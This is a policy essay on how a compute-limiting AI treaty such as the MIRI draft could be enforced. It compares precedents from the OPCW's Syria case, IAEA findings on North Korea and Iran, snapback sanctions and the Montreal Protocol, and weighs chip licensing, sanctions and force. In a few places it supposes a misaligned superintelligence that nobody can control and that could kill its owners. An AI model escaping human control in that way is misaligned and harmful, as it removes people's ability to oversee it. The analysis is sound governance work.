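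The OPCW's decision, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), imposed few penalties. Syria lost its vote in the Conference and the Council, the right to stand for election to the Council, and the right to hold office in either body or their subsidiary organs. The suspension was "without prejudice" to Syria's obligations, so Syria still had to declare and destroy its weapons and admit inspectors. It would get its rights back once the director-general reported that it had completed all three of the measures from July 2020. Syrian diplomats could still attend meetings and submit documents, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. Syria was the first member to lose its rights since the OPCW began work in 1997, according to Quinn and Masterson's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (2021).

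The penalty didn't change the Assad government's behaviour. In November 2023 the Conference found that Syria still possessed chemical weapons and still hadn't given a complete declaration. It then used the collective-measures paragraph for the first time, recommending that members stop transfers to Syria of certain precursor chemicals, and of dual-use manufacturing equipment and related technology (OPCW, 2023). AP reported that the vote was 69 to 10 with 45 abstentions. The recommendation came two and a half years after the Conference had taken away Syria's vote, and it had less support than that earlier decision.

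Assad's government fell in December 2024. The OPCW's director-general visited Damascus in February 2025, and from March his teams collected samples, interviewed former experts and obtained documents that had been unavailable for more than a decade, according to Abdulghany. In October the Council noted the opportunity for a working relationship with Syria after "more than 11 years of obstruction from the former Syrian regime" (OPCW, *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons*, 2025).

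Syria still hadn't met the condition set in 2021, so in November 2025 the Conference changed the procedure and authorised the Council to restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made". The Conference added, in the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), that this set no precedent.

In May 2026 the OPCW announced that dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets had been found in Syria. Syria added weapons and sites to its declaration on 15 June. Abdulghany writes that two weeks later 19 of the Secretariat's 26 outstanding issues were still unresolved. The Council nevertheless restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July. Qatar had drafted the decision and 66 other states co-sponsored it, according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs,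 2026).

Disarmament has continued since. OPCW teams verified in August that Syria had destroyed 42 of the newly found aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). SANA, the Syrian state news agency, reported that this was the first destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria that the OPCW had verified since 2014. In early November an OPCW team found what was probably more equipment for making or using such weapons. Later that month a Syrian delegation in The Hague called for a timetable for finishing the inspections and ending the exceptional measures that still apply to the country, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*.

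Keeping Syria bound by the Convention helped bring about this outcome. The new government inherited the duty to declare and destroy the weapons, and inspectors could return without anyone negotiating a new treaty. It is hard to credit the suspension. Syria lost its vote in 2021, but Assad kept obstructing inspectors until he fell, and the suspension did not cause his fall. The suspended rights did give the new government something to ask for, although a government that wanted to end its country's isolation might well have cooperated anyway.

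A similar delay would be a problem under a compute treaty. Investigators spent years establishing the facts, and then more than nine months passed between the Council's request and the loss of the vote. In nine months, Norland's 5,000 chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, some sixty times the MIRI draft's limit for a single run.

### What a compute treaty could withhold

The dispute procedure in MIRI's draft AI agreement borrows from Article XII and two other articles of the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the commentary in *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Convention gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification. MIRI shortened this to five because digital developments spread so quickly.

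A compute treaty could also offer its members more than the OPCW does. Assad's government lost its vote and its right to hold office in the OPCW, and later some imports it could use to make weapons. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting states to their agreement by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If a state's hospitals, banks and software firms come to rely on that access, the committee could withhold something the state values.

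Voting rights would be the easiest to suspend, and their loss would probably do the violator the least harm. It would matter most to a state with a seat on a small council that sets thresholds and approves inspections, and very little to an ordinary member with one vote among a hundred or more.

Refusing approval for new training runs would hurt more. Under the MIRI draft, any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval, so the committee could refuse every application from Norland until it opened its warehouse. This would take effect at once and place almost no burden on the other members. But it would fall on Norland's law-abiding developers, who apply for approval, rather than on whoever ran the secret cluster without applying. The committee would hope that these developers put pressure on their government, which is more plausible in some countries than in others.

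Stopping chip exports to Norland would affect the whole country, though slowly. The MIRI draft denies AI chips to states that haven't joined, mainly to stop anyone from building superintelligence outside the agreement. That rule wouldn't automatically apply to Norland, which would still be a party after its breach, so the treaty would need a clause that lets the committee deny chips to a violator as if it were a non-member. Norland then couldn't regain its chip supply by leaving, because the rule for non-members would apply to it.

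A state that owns few chips can rent them in a data centre abroad. Cloud providers could cut off that access within hours and restore it as quickly, so suspending cloud access works better as a temporary penalty than suspending chip exports. But providers would need to know who their customers are, because Norland could rent through a front company in Sudria. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a paper on building a "Pause Button" for AI, includes identity checks on compute buyers among its tracking measures. Governments are already willing to restrict cloud access outside any treaty. In November 2026, the United States moved to restrict China's remote access to certain chips.

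### Licences built into the chip

Export controls and cloud bans don't affect a chip already in Norland's warehouse. To restrict its use, the treaty would need some control inside the chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose several, including a cap on the number of operations and *offline licensing*.

In a typical offline licensing scheme, each chip contains a secure module with its own identity and a copy of the regulator's public key, which can check signatures but not produce them. The regulator signs a licence for that chip, valid for a fixed time or a fixed number of operations. The owner loads the licence as a small file, so the chip never has to connect to the internet. The module checks the signature and counts down the time or operations remaining. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows to a fraction of its speed. The regulator revokes permission by not issuing the next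 licence.

A smuggled chip would therefore be of little use, because nobody could license it without revealing it. For declared chips, the length of the licence determines how fast the penalty works. Suppose Norland had declared its 5,000 chips and obtained 30-day licences, then thrown out the inspectors on the first day. Before the licences expired, the chips could perform about 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than six times the limit. The licences would have to expire in less than five days to keep the chips under the limit. But then every lawful data centre in the world would need new licences twice a week, and a failure at the licensing office could shut them all down.

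The MIRI draft includes an option for chips that stop working unless several parties renew their licence. No single government could then keep a violator's chips running by itself. Depending on how many signatures renewal requires, a single government might also be unable to shut them down.

None of this was ready when its proponents wrote about it. In September 2025 Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledged that not all their mechanisms were "deployment-ready", particularly those that require changes to hardware. Two months later Scher and colleagues wrote that the coalition would still have to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips, and they expected that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. Chipmakers may have made progress since, but as of late November 2026 no AI chip is known to enforce a licence that several governments must renew. A finished design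 would also not affect chips already sold without it, which would work without a licence until they wore out.

### States that don't need what the treaty offers

The repeated game from the previous section can show how much a violator has to depend on the benefits. Let *b* be the value, per round, of everything the committee can withhold. If a state that gets caught stops cheating but loses those benefits permanently, *b* takes the place of *c − p* in the earlier condition:

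*r q b* ≥ (*d − c*)(1 − *r*)

With the same illustrative values as before (*c* = 3, *d* = 5 and *r* = 0.9), suspending a benefit worth 2 per round deters cheating if the detection rate is at least 0.11, the same rate that the threat of general release required. If the benefit is worth 0.5, the rate must be at least 0.44. If it is worth only 0.2, which might overstate the value of a single vote, even certain detection won't deter cheating.

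The calculation assumes that the state stops cheating when caught. If it carries on, as Assad's government did, it keeps the gains from cheating and loses only the benefits. Cheating is then the better choice unless *b* is at least (*d − c*)/*r*, which is about 2.2 here, even if detection is certain. So for a defiant state, the benefits must be worth more than the violation. If its leaders believe that superintelligence would give them lasting dominance, no supply of ordinary chips is worth that much to them.

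Suspending rights puts the least pressure on a state that makes its own chips, because it doesn't need exports or foreign clouds and can leave the licensing module out of the chips it makes for itself. The United States and China, where most frontier development takes place, are the most likely to be in that position. A committee could probably make Norland comply by withholding chips, but it would have the least leverage over the states whose violations other members would fear most.

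Supporters of this view can reply that hardly any country makes advanced chips by itself. The MIRI draft controls exports of chip manufacturing inputs as well as chips, so a violator with its own factories could be left without machines or replacement parts. Even the United States depends on TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. But cutting off those supplies would take years to work, and it is hard to imagine Taiwan and the Netherlands doing that to the United States.

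A better reply is to act before the breach, while relations are still good. The treaty could put inspectors in every chip factory, including those of the great powers, and require the licensing module in every AI chip made there. If a state later decided to cheat, most of its chips would need outside approval. It could expel the inspectors and start making unlocked chips, but it would have to build up a new stock, and the other members would know something was wrong.

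### Who holds the switch

A government that accepts licensed chips gives foreigners the power to turn off part of its economy. They might use that power in a trade dispute unrelated to AI safety, or threaten to use it just before an election. A mistaken finding could stop chips that a hospital was using to read scans. Criminals or a hostile intelligence service might steal the signing keys and issue licences to anyone. Al Ramiah and colleagues also mention remote shutdown of large clusters, but an attacker might be able to send the shutdown command.

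The number of keyholders who must refuse in order to stop a chip depends on how many signatures a renewal requires. If *n* parties hold keys and a renewal needs *k* signatures, it takes *n − k* + 1 refusals. With seven keyholders and all seven signatures required, any one of them can stop Norland's chips by not signing. If four signatures are enough, four keyholders have to refuse. If one is enough, a single keyholder friendly to Norland can keep its chips running even if the other six refuse.

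With only two keyholders, as in a first American–Chinese agreement, renewal must require either both signatures or just one. If it requires both, each government can switch off the other's chips at any time by refusing to sign. If it requires one, each can renew its own, and the lock restrains neither. Some strategists might welcome the two-signature rule as mutual deterrence, but neither the Pentagon nor the People's Liberation Army seems likely to accept it for its own data centres.

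Drafters could reduce the danger in other ways. They could limit the lock to training, so that existing AI services kept running while Norland and the committee argued. Scher and colleagues already want monitoring to distinguish training from the use of finished models, though a lock that could do this reliably would be harder to build than an off switch. Licences could slow the chips gradually over several weeks, giving the state time to appeal. The treaty could also require parties to cite a formal finding when they refuse to renew a licence, and have the licence renew automatically if there is no such finding. Each safeguard also gives a real violator more time or another way to keep its chips running.

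Even with good safeguards, a state that fears losing access to chips has a reason to build its own, which nobody else controls. If enough states did so, they would no longer need the supply that the penalty depends on. A committee could still suspend such a state's vote, as the OPCW did with Syria, but it would have little else to withhold.

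## The case for moving from a finding to sanctions and force

Taking away a state's vote or its chip supply affects what it can do later, but doesn't stop a training run already under way in a bunker. Some writers believe that one such run could produce a system nobody can control, so they think a later penalty offers no protection. They want a finding of non-compliance to lead quickly to action against the project itself, beginning with sanctions and going as far as air strikes if nothing else works.

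### Stopping a run before it finishes

A state that finishes training a dangerous model keeps the model and can copy it. If the model is the uncontrollable superintelligence that Scher and colleagues fear, there might be nobody left to impose a penalty.

Scher pointed out in his talk that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner along with the rest of the world. A government that believed this would have no reason to cheat. A government that doesn't believe it may see a reckless project as a route to power. To deter such a government, other states have to threaten it with something it does fear, which is the purpose of the MIRI draft's provisions on force.

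The repeated game used earlier supports part of this argument. With a payoff of *c* = 3 for complying and a weight of 0.9 on the next round, a state that gains *d* = 22 from one round of cheating comes out ahead even if detection is certain. If the other members stop the project, the cheat never collects the 22. Let *s* be the chance that they find and stop it in time, and *x* what the cheat receives in that round if they do. Suppose also that everyone then goes back to complying. Cheating brings (1 − *s*)*d* + *sx* on average, so compliance is at least as good when

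*s* ≥ (*d − c*)/(*d − x*)

With *x* = 1, the others must succeed about 90% of the time. If their action also deprives the cheat of its data centres and much of its trade, so that *x* is −10, about 59% is enough. The condition no longer depends on the weight given to the next round, so the threat also works on an impatient government. But the formula leaves out the harm enforcement does to everyone else, which could include a war after an air strike.

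It also takes time to find a project and agree to stop it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a state with chips already installed could move too fast for others to intervene. Destroying the world's AI chips and chip factories might give other states a decade or more of warning. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips, because existing AI is useful, and to rely on monitoring and the will to enforce.

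### Who may act under Article XII

Article XII of the MIRI draft authorises "Protective Actions". These include cyber operations to sabotage AI development, the seizure of chip clusters, and military attacks on AI hardware. Any party may take them against another party, a state outside the agreement, or a non-state actor such as a company.

The acting state needs credible evidence that the target is conducting, or "imminently intends to conduct", activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence in violation of the draft's rules on training, chips or research. The article does not define credible evidence. Because the parties assume that unauthorised development above the training limits is aimed at superintelligence, evidence of an illegal training run would probably be enough. Norland's warehouse is a harder case because the hidden chips break the rule on declared facilities,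 but that alone does not show what they are for. If nobody can show that the chips have trained a model above the limits, or are about to, an attacker would need other evidence of what Norland meant to do with them.

Any action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Parties would normally try milder steps first, such as trade and asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. They can skip these in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". That exception could cover most important cases, since Norland's chips can pass the training limit in less than five days and sanctions usually take months to have an effect.

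When the action begins, or as soon as security permits, the acting state must publish a statement explaining the protective purpose, identifying the targeted activities and assets, and promising to stop once the target meets stated conditions. The state may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a government or pursuing wider military aims. It must end the action when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased, when the target verifiably gives up or destroys the hardware, or when the acting state decides that the threat has abated. Norland would therefore know what it had to do to end an attack.

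The other parties promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or an act of aggression, and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions. If Norland is a party, it has made this promise too, so the agreement would forbid it to retaliate for the bombing of its own data centre. A government seems very unlikely to comply. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American air base in Qatar. The promise might do more to restrain Norland's allies.

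The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds that an attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can use the same measures against the attacker as against any violator, including a call for sanctions. But the Council's first members, the United States and China, are also the states most capable of such an attack, so one of them would often be reviewing its own attack. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, has a fifteen-member Council that decides by majority and reports its review to all the parties. Smaller states would probably trust that arrangement more, though five of the fifteen seats still belong to the permanent members of the Security Council.

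### Acting without a finding

Under Article XII, a party needs credible evidence, but it doesn't have to wait for the Executive Council to find a violation and recommend Protective Actions. A state could therefore attack based on its own intelligence before the Council had met.

Scher and colleagues hope that their procedure is fast enough for parties to wait for a ruling. An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours, but it has five days to explain itself and then 24 hours to open a suspected site. If it used all of that time, about six days would pass, in which Norland's chips could perform roughly 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. By then the run would already be over the limit. The drafters concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

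Operation Desert Fox, one of the precedents they cite, illustrates the danger. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998 after it obstructed UN weapons inspectors. The inspectors left just before the bombing, and Iraq didn't let inspectors return until November 2002. Four months later the United States and Britain invaded, claiming to have strong intelligence that Iraq had forbidden weapons. The inspectors had found no stockpiles, and American search teams found none after the invasion either.

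Many officials in Washington and London would have called that evidence credible. A committee can be wrong too, but a state that needs a finding must at least show its evidence to people who may reject it. The drafters could allow parties to act alone only in ways that are easy to undo, such as cutting a suspected site's power or network links, and require a finding before anyone destroys anything. That rule would not cover an emergency in which only destruction works, and supporters of Article XII consider such an emergency the reason for having the article.

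### Force and the UN Charter

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. The Security Council can authorise force to maintain or restore peace. Otherwise a state may use force only in self-defence, which Article 51 permits "if an armed attack occurs" and until the Council has taken the necessary measures. The Charter makes no exception for treaty violations, so a committee's finding against Norland would not by itself make an attack on Norland lawful. The law of countermeasures also excludes force.

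The MIRI draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, and its parties recognise that self-defence may require pre-emptive action because of the scale and speed of the threat. The legal objection is that training a model is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first if an attack is about to happen. They often cite US Secretary of State Daniel Webster, who wrote in the 1840s, after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline*, that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Far fewer accept a strike against a danger that may develop later. A panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General concluded in 2004 that a state facing such a danger should take its case to the Security Council.

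Practice supports the same conclusion. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. After the 2025 strikes on Iran, Rafael Grossi, director-general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), took the position that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the Charter's principles, according to a Persian text of his November 2026 report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak.

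Article XII requires only that the forbidden AI activity be imminent, whereas in the debate about self-defence the attack itself must be imminent. A state about to switch on an illegal cluster meets the Article XII test, though it may be years from harming anyone.

The drafters argue that the last chance to act may come before anything resembling an attack. Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to stop before a dangerous system exists, because nobody can reliably predict when training will produce one and it may be impossible to control afterwards. Some governments and lawyers have defended a similar reading of imminence in cases of terrorism, where the victim may not get a later opportunity to act. The drafters add that states use force to protect themselves whether or not a treaty mentions it, and that an explicit clause makes it possible to limit that force.

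A treaty can't make such attacks lawful just by declaring them so. The Charter prevails over any conflicting agreement, and the International Law Commission cited a treaty contemplating an unlawful use of force as an example of one that would be void. A party could perhaps consent in advance to specific measures on its own territory, such as the seizure of undeclared chips, but lawyers disagree about whether that consent would still be valid if the government objected when the soldiers arrived. Article XII also covers states that never joined the treaty and so never consented. The website version describes its drafters as "not well-versed in international law" and offers its text as an illustration, so a negotiated clause might look quite different.

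### North Korea

Most of the evidence about what happens after a finding comes from two nuclear cases. Both concern the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections under *safeguards agreements*. The IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, decides whether a state has complied and reports non-compliance to the Security Council.

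North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992. Inspectors soon suspected that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In February 1993, after other states supplied intelligence, the inspectors asked for a special inspection, and North Korea refused. On 12 March it gave three months' notice that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported the case to the Security Council. The Council urged North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. In June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it.

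In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The agreement broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, and on 10 January 2003 it announced it was leaving the NPT the next day, claiming it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. In February the Board again found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which imposed no sanctions for more than three years.

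North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1718, which banned trade in major weapons and in nuclear and missile technology. The Council went on to extend the sanctions to North Korea's coal exports and oil supplies, but the country had carried out five more tests by September 2017 and still has nuclear weapons.

Scher and colleagues cite Resolution 1718 as a precedent for their rule that a state remains exposed to Protective Actions after withdrawal, because the Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after it said it had left the NPT. They also admit that the consequences were not enough to stop North Korea. Their own withdrawal clause relies on the departing state to give up its large chip clusters, but a government that suddenly expels inspectors is unlikely to ship its chips abroad on request. As a stronger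 safeguard, they suggest keeping important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. The United States and China would probably resist this more than almost anything else in the draft.

### Iran and snapback

On 24 September 2005 the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by concealing nuclear work for many years. It didn't report Iran to the Security Council until 4 February 2006. Iran responded by resuming enrichment and stopped allowing the more intrusive inspections it had accepted voluntarily. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December and added more until 2010, but Iran's stock of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, grew to about 19,000.

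The July 2015 deal reversed much of this. Iran accepted tighter inspections, gave up most of its enriched uranium and agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons. In return, it got sanctions relief. The governments negotiating with Iran had to decide what would happen if it cheated. They could ask the Security Council for new sanctions, but Russia or China could veto them.

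Their solution was *snapback*. Any state in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was significantly failing to meet its commitments. The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, so the United States, Britain or France could bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, and Russia and China could not stop them.

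The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. When the United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, most Council members replied that it had given up the right by leaving.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. By then the IAEA Board had made a new finding of non-compliance, and Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear plants. A Security Council resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed on 19 September with four votes in favor, and a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay their return failed a week later. The sanctions came back on the night of 27 September, New York time. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid, which made the sanctions harder to enforce.

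Drafters of a compute treaty could copy this voting rule. Norland's access to foreign chips might lapse 30 days after a formal complaint unless the committee voted to continue it, so one ally on the committee could not protect Norland. But a hostile state could file a complaint without good grounds, and Norland would still have to win a vote to keep its access. Thirty days is also long enough for Norland's existing chips to finish a forbidden run.

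### Iran after the 2025 finding

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully on nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June. On the day of the finding, Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on 13 June. The inspectors have still not seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

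The IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi replied that a safeguards agreement can't be suspended under any circumstances, according to Tabnak's text. He and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on 9 September on procedures for restarting inspections, as the snapback deadline approached. Iran declared the Cairo agreement void on 20 November, after the sanctions had returned and on the same day the Board passed another resolution.

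A second war began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The attackers again hit nuclear sites. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi expected inspections to follow. But Tehran insisted that the key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

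The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after its finding, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would block Western pressure in the Council (Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026)). Iran's foreign ministry spokesman said that the supposed non-compliance resulted from the American and Israeli attacks (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026)). The attacks could explain the dispute over access to the damaged sites, but the Board made its finding before they began.

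In mid-November 2026 the IAEA asked Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors return (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran's deputy foreign minister refused on 15 November, saying the bombed sites would stay closed until Iran's conditions were met and the war was definitively over. He said the request was probably meant to measure how well American weapons had worked (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). His suspicion is self-serving, but an inspector's report on a bombed site would tell the attacker what to hit next. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". In the previous quarter the IAEA had inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

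### What followed the findings

None of the four findings brought full compliance within a year. Both governments later accepted real limits, North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015, but each did so in a negotiated deal that gave it something in return. Sanctions may have helped persuade Iran to negotiate, but so may the election of a new Iranian president in 2013 and American willingness to accept some enrichment. The sequence of events doesn't show how much each of these mattered, or what either government would have done without a finding.

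A finding doesn't authorise an attack, and neither of the two findings against North Korea led to one. The Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site in 1994 but feared a war that would devastate Seoul. Israel began striking Iran one day after the finding against it. Israel must have prepared an operation of that size long before, so the finding can hardly have caused the attack, though it may have affected the timing or made the attack easier to justify. A compute committee would have to expect governments to use its findings in the same way.

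The use of force more clearly harmed inspections. Inspectors were still working in Iran when the Board voted in June 2025, and they left because of the bombing. Iran's government then kept them out, citing the attacks and the agency's failure to condemn them. Iran might have restricted inspections anyway, as it did after the 2006 referral. North Korea had already expelled inspectors when the Board made its second finding against it.

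Supporters of force can point out that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. Grossi said in October 2026 that the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. But before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site and can't verify where the rest is, though that isn't evidence that Iran has diverted any of it.

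AI would make this problem worse. Bombing Norland's warehouse in the first days of a training run would destroy the chips and probably end the run. After the run, Norland would also have the model. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive, so someone could carry a copy out before the attack. The attack would probably also drive out the inspectors who might have looked for copies.

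The threat of force is weakest against the United States and China. Both have nuclear weapons, and an air strike on a data centre in either country could start a far worse disaster than the one it was meant to prevent. Article XII formally applies to both, but each would probably rely on cyber sabotage, trade restrictions and pressure on the other's suppliers, and would have to begin before the training run was finished.

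## The case for private consultation before any declaration

Norland's hidden warehouse would alarm every other member, but most violations of a compute treaty would probably be more mundane. A ministry might file its register two weeks late or leave a building out of its chip count. If the committee publicly declared a breach each time, governments would soon stop reporting their own mistakes. Supporters of private consultation want the committee to ask the state for an explanation, and offer help if needed, before making any public finding.

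### Why states break treaties

The best-known version of this argument is in *On Compliance*, where Chayes and Chayes (1993) claimed that governments seldom set out to defy a treaty. They admitted that nobody can prove this by counting, since there is no sensible way to total the times states have kept or broken their word. They adopted it as a working assumption for three reasons. Officials follow an existing rule because weighing the pros and cons every time would take too much effort. Governments also negotiate treaties to suit their own interests, and most of them feel some obligation to keep a promise.

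Many apparent violations may start with unclear wording. In the 1980s, Pentagon lawyers checked tests of space-based missile defences against internal rules, and the United States cited those checks to claim that it was complying with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The rules were secret, so Soviet lawyers had never seen them. A compute treaty could lead to many similar disputes. Scholefield and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether a threshold should count only a model's initial training or also the computing used to refine and run it afterwards. They also cite a proposal to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months, which means the limit could change while a laboratory was halfway through a run.

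A state may also lack the means to comply. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption as required, and most of the others were developing countries without the necessary expertise. Richer states have trouble too. Suppliers in the United States and West Germany sold to Iraq's secret nuclear programme, although both governments had export controls. A small country that had to update a register of AI chips every 90 days might well fall behind without hiding anything.

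The third cause is time. After signing a treaty, a government may need years to pass laws, hire inspectors and change what companies do. Chayes and Chayes concluded that a treaty needs an acceptable level of compliance rather than a perfect one, much as the police tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit. They preferred help and discussion to sanctions, which they considered costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. But they accepted that members should tolerate less when they rely heavily on each other's compliance, as they do in security treaties. A compute treaty would surely belong in that group.

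### The Montreal Protocol and Russia

The Montreal Protocol has one of the clearest procedures built on this approach. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance procedure* (1998), a member that doubts another's compliance writes to the secretariat with evidence. The secretariat forwards the complaint to the accused state within two weeks, and that state normally has three months to reply. A state that can't comply despite an honest effort can also report itself. A committee of ten members, which usually meets twice a year, then looks for the causes and seeks "an amicable solution". The committee must protect confidential information, and no state involved in a case can help write the recommendations on it. The full meeting of the parties makes the decision.

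The parties can choose from a graded list of measures, which they adopted in 1992 through the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/5*. The Secretariat's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* begins with assistance, such as money, training and help with collecting data, then moves to cautions, and finally to the suspension of specific rights and privileges, including those concerning trade and access to funds.

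Russia gave the procedure its first serious test. Industrialised members had to stop nearly all production of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the start of 1996. In May 1995 Russia told the other parties that it couldn't meet the deadline and asked for several more years. The committee questioned Russian officials about their plans. That December the parties recommended international aid, but only if Russia settled any problems with the committee. They also restricted Russian exports of the chemicals, over Russia's objections. Foreign governments and the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, then helped pay to close the factories, and production stopped in December 2000.

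Russia complied nearly five years late but stayed in the treaty throughout. It needed the aid because its economy had collapsed and its factories had little money to convert. But a public decision also imposed trade restrictions on Russia and attached conditions to the aid. The other parties could wait because five more years of Russian production, though harmful, would not ruin the ozone layer. Meanwhile, smugglers sold Russian CFCs in Western countries.

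### Does high compliance show that enforcement is unnecessary?

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, published three years after *On Compliance*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) challenged what they called the managerial school. They accepted that states mostly keep their treaties, but objected to the conclusion that enforcement therefore matters little. Governments choose which treaties to sign, so compliance may be high only because they choose treaties that are easy to keep.

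Comparing treaties fairly requires knowing how hard they are to keep. Downs and colleagues define a treaty's *depth* as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties bring larger gains, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the gains, so they need heavier punishments. In the paper's numerical example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5%, the threat of returning to the old tariffs for two rounds is enough to stop either from cheating. But even the threat of a permanent return can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

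They then argue that many of the successes attributed to management were shallow. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level, and its successor left room for nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70%. Most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol. The deeper arms treaties signed around the end of the Cold War had little formal enforcement, which makes them harder for this argument to explain. They reply that the Soviet Union was changing so much politically that it might have cut its weapons anyway.

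The oil tanker example is the most useful one for compute. For over two decades, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers kept discharging many times the legal amount. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks, which made much of the discharge unnecessary and were far easier to inspect than a discharge in mid-ocean. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Similarly, a committee could probably check a chip's registration more easily than what the chip had computed, but owners would still need a reason to register it.

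By this measure, a treaty like the MIRI draft would be extremely deep. It would ban training runs smaller than some that companies have already used to produce publicly released models, and it would require the United States and China to stop work that both consider vital. The good record of shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence of how states would behave under it. Russia's case also fits this side of the argument fairly well, since the ozone rules required a lot of Russia by 1995, and the other parties had to use money and trade restrictions to get it to comply.

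The two schools disagree less about whether to consult first than about what penalty, if any, should back up the consultation. Downs and colleagues think openness and enforcement work best together, though they concede that new technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than either. Chayes and Chayes never denied that some violations are deliberate. A committee could usually consult first and still have a penalty ready.

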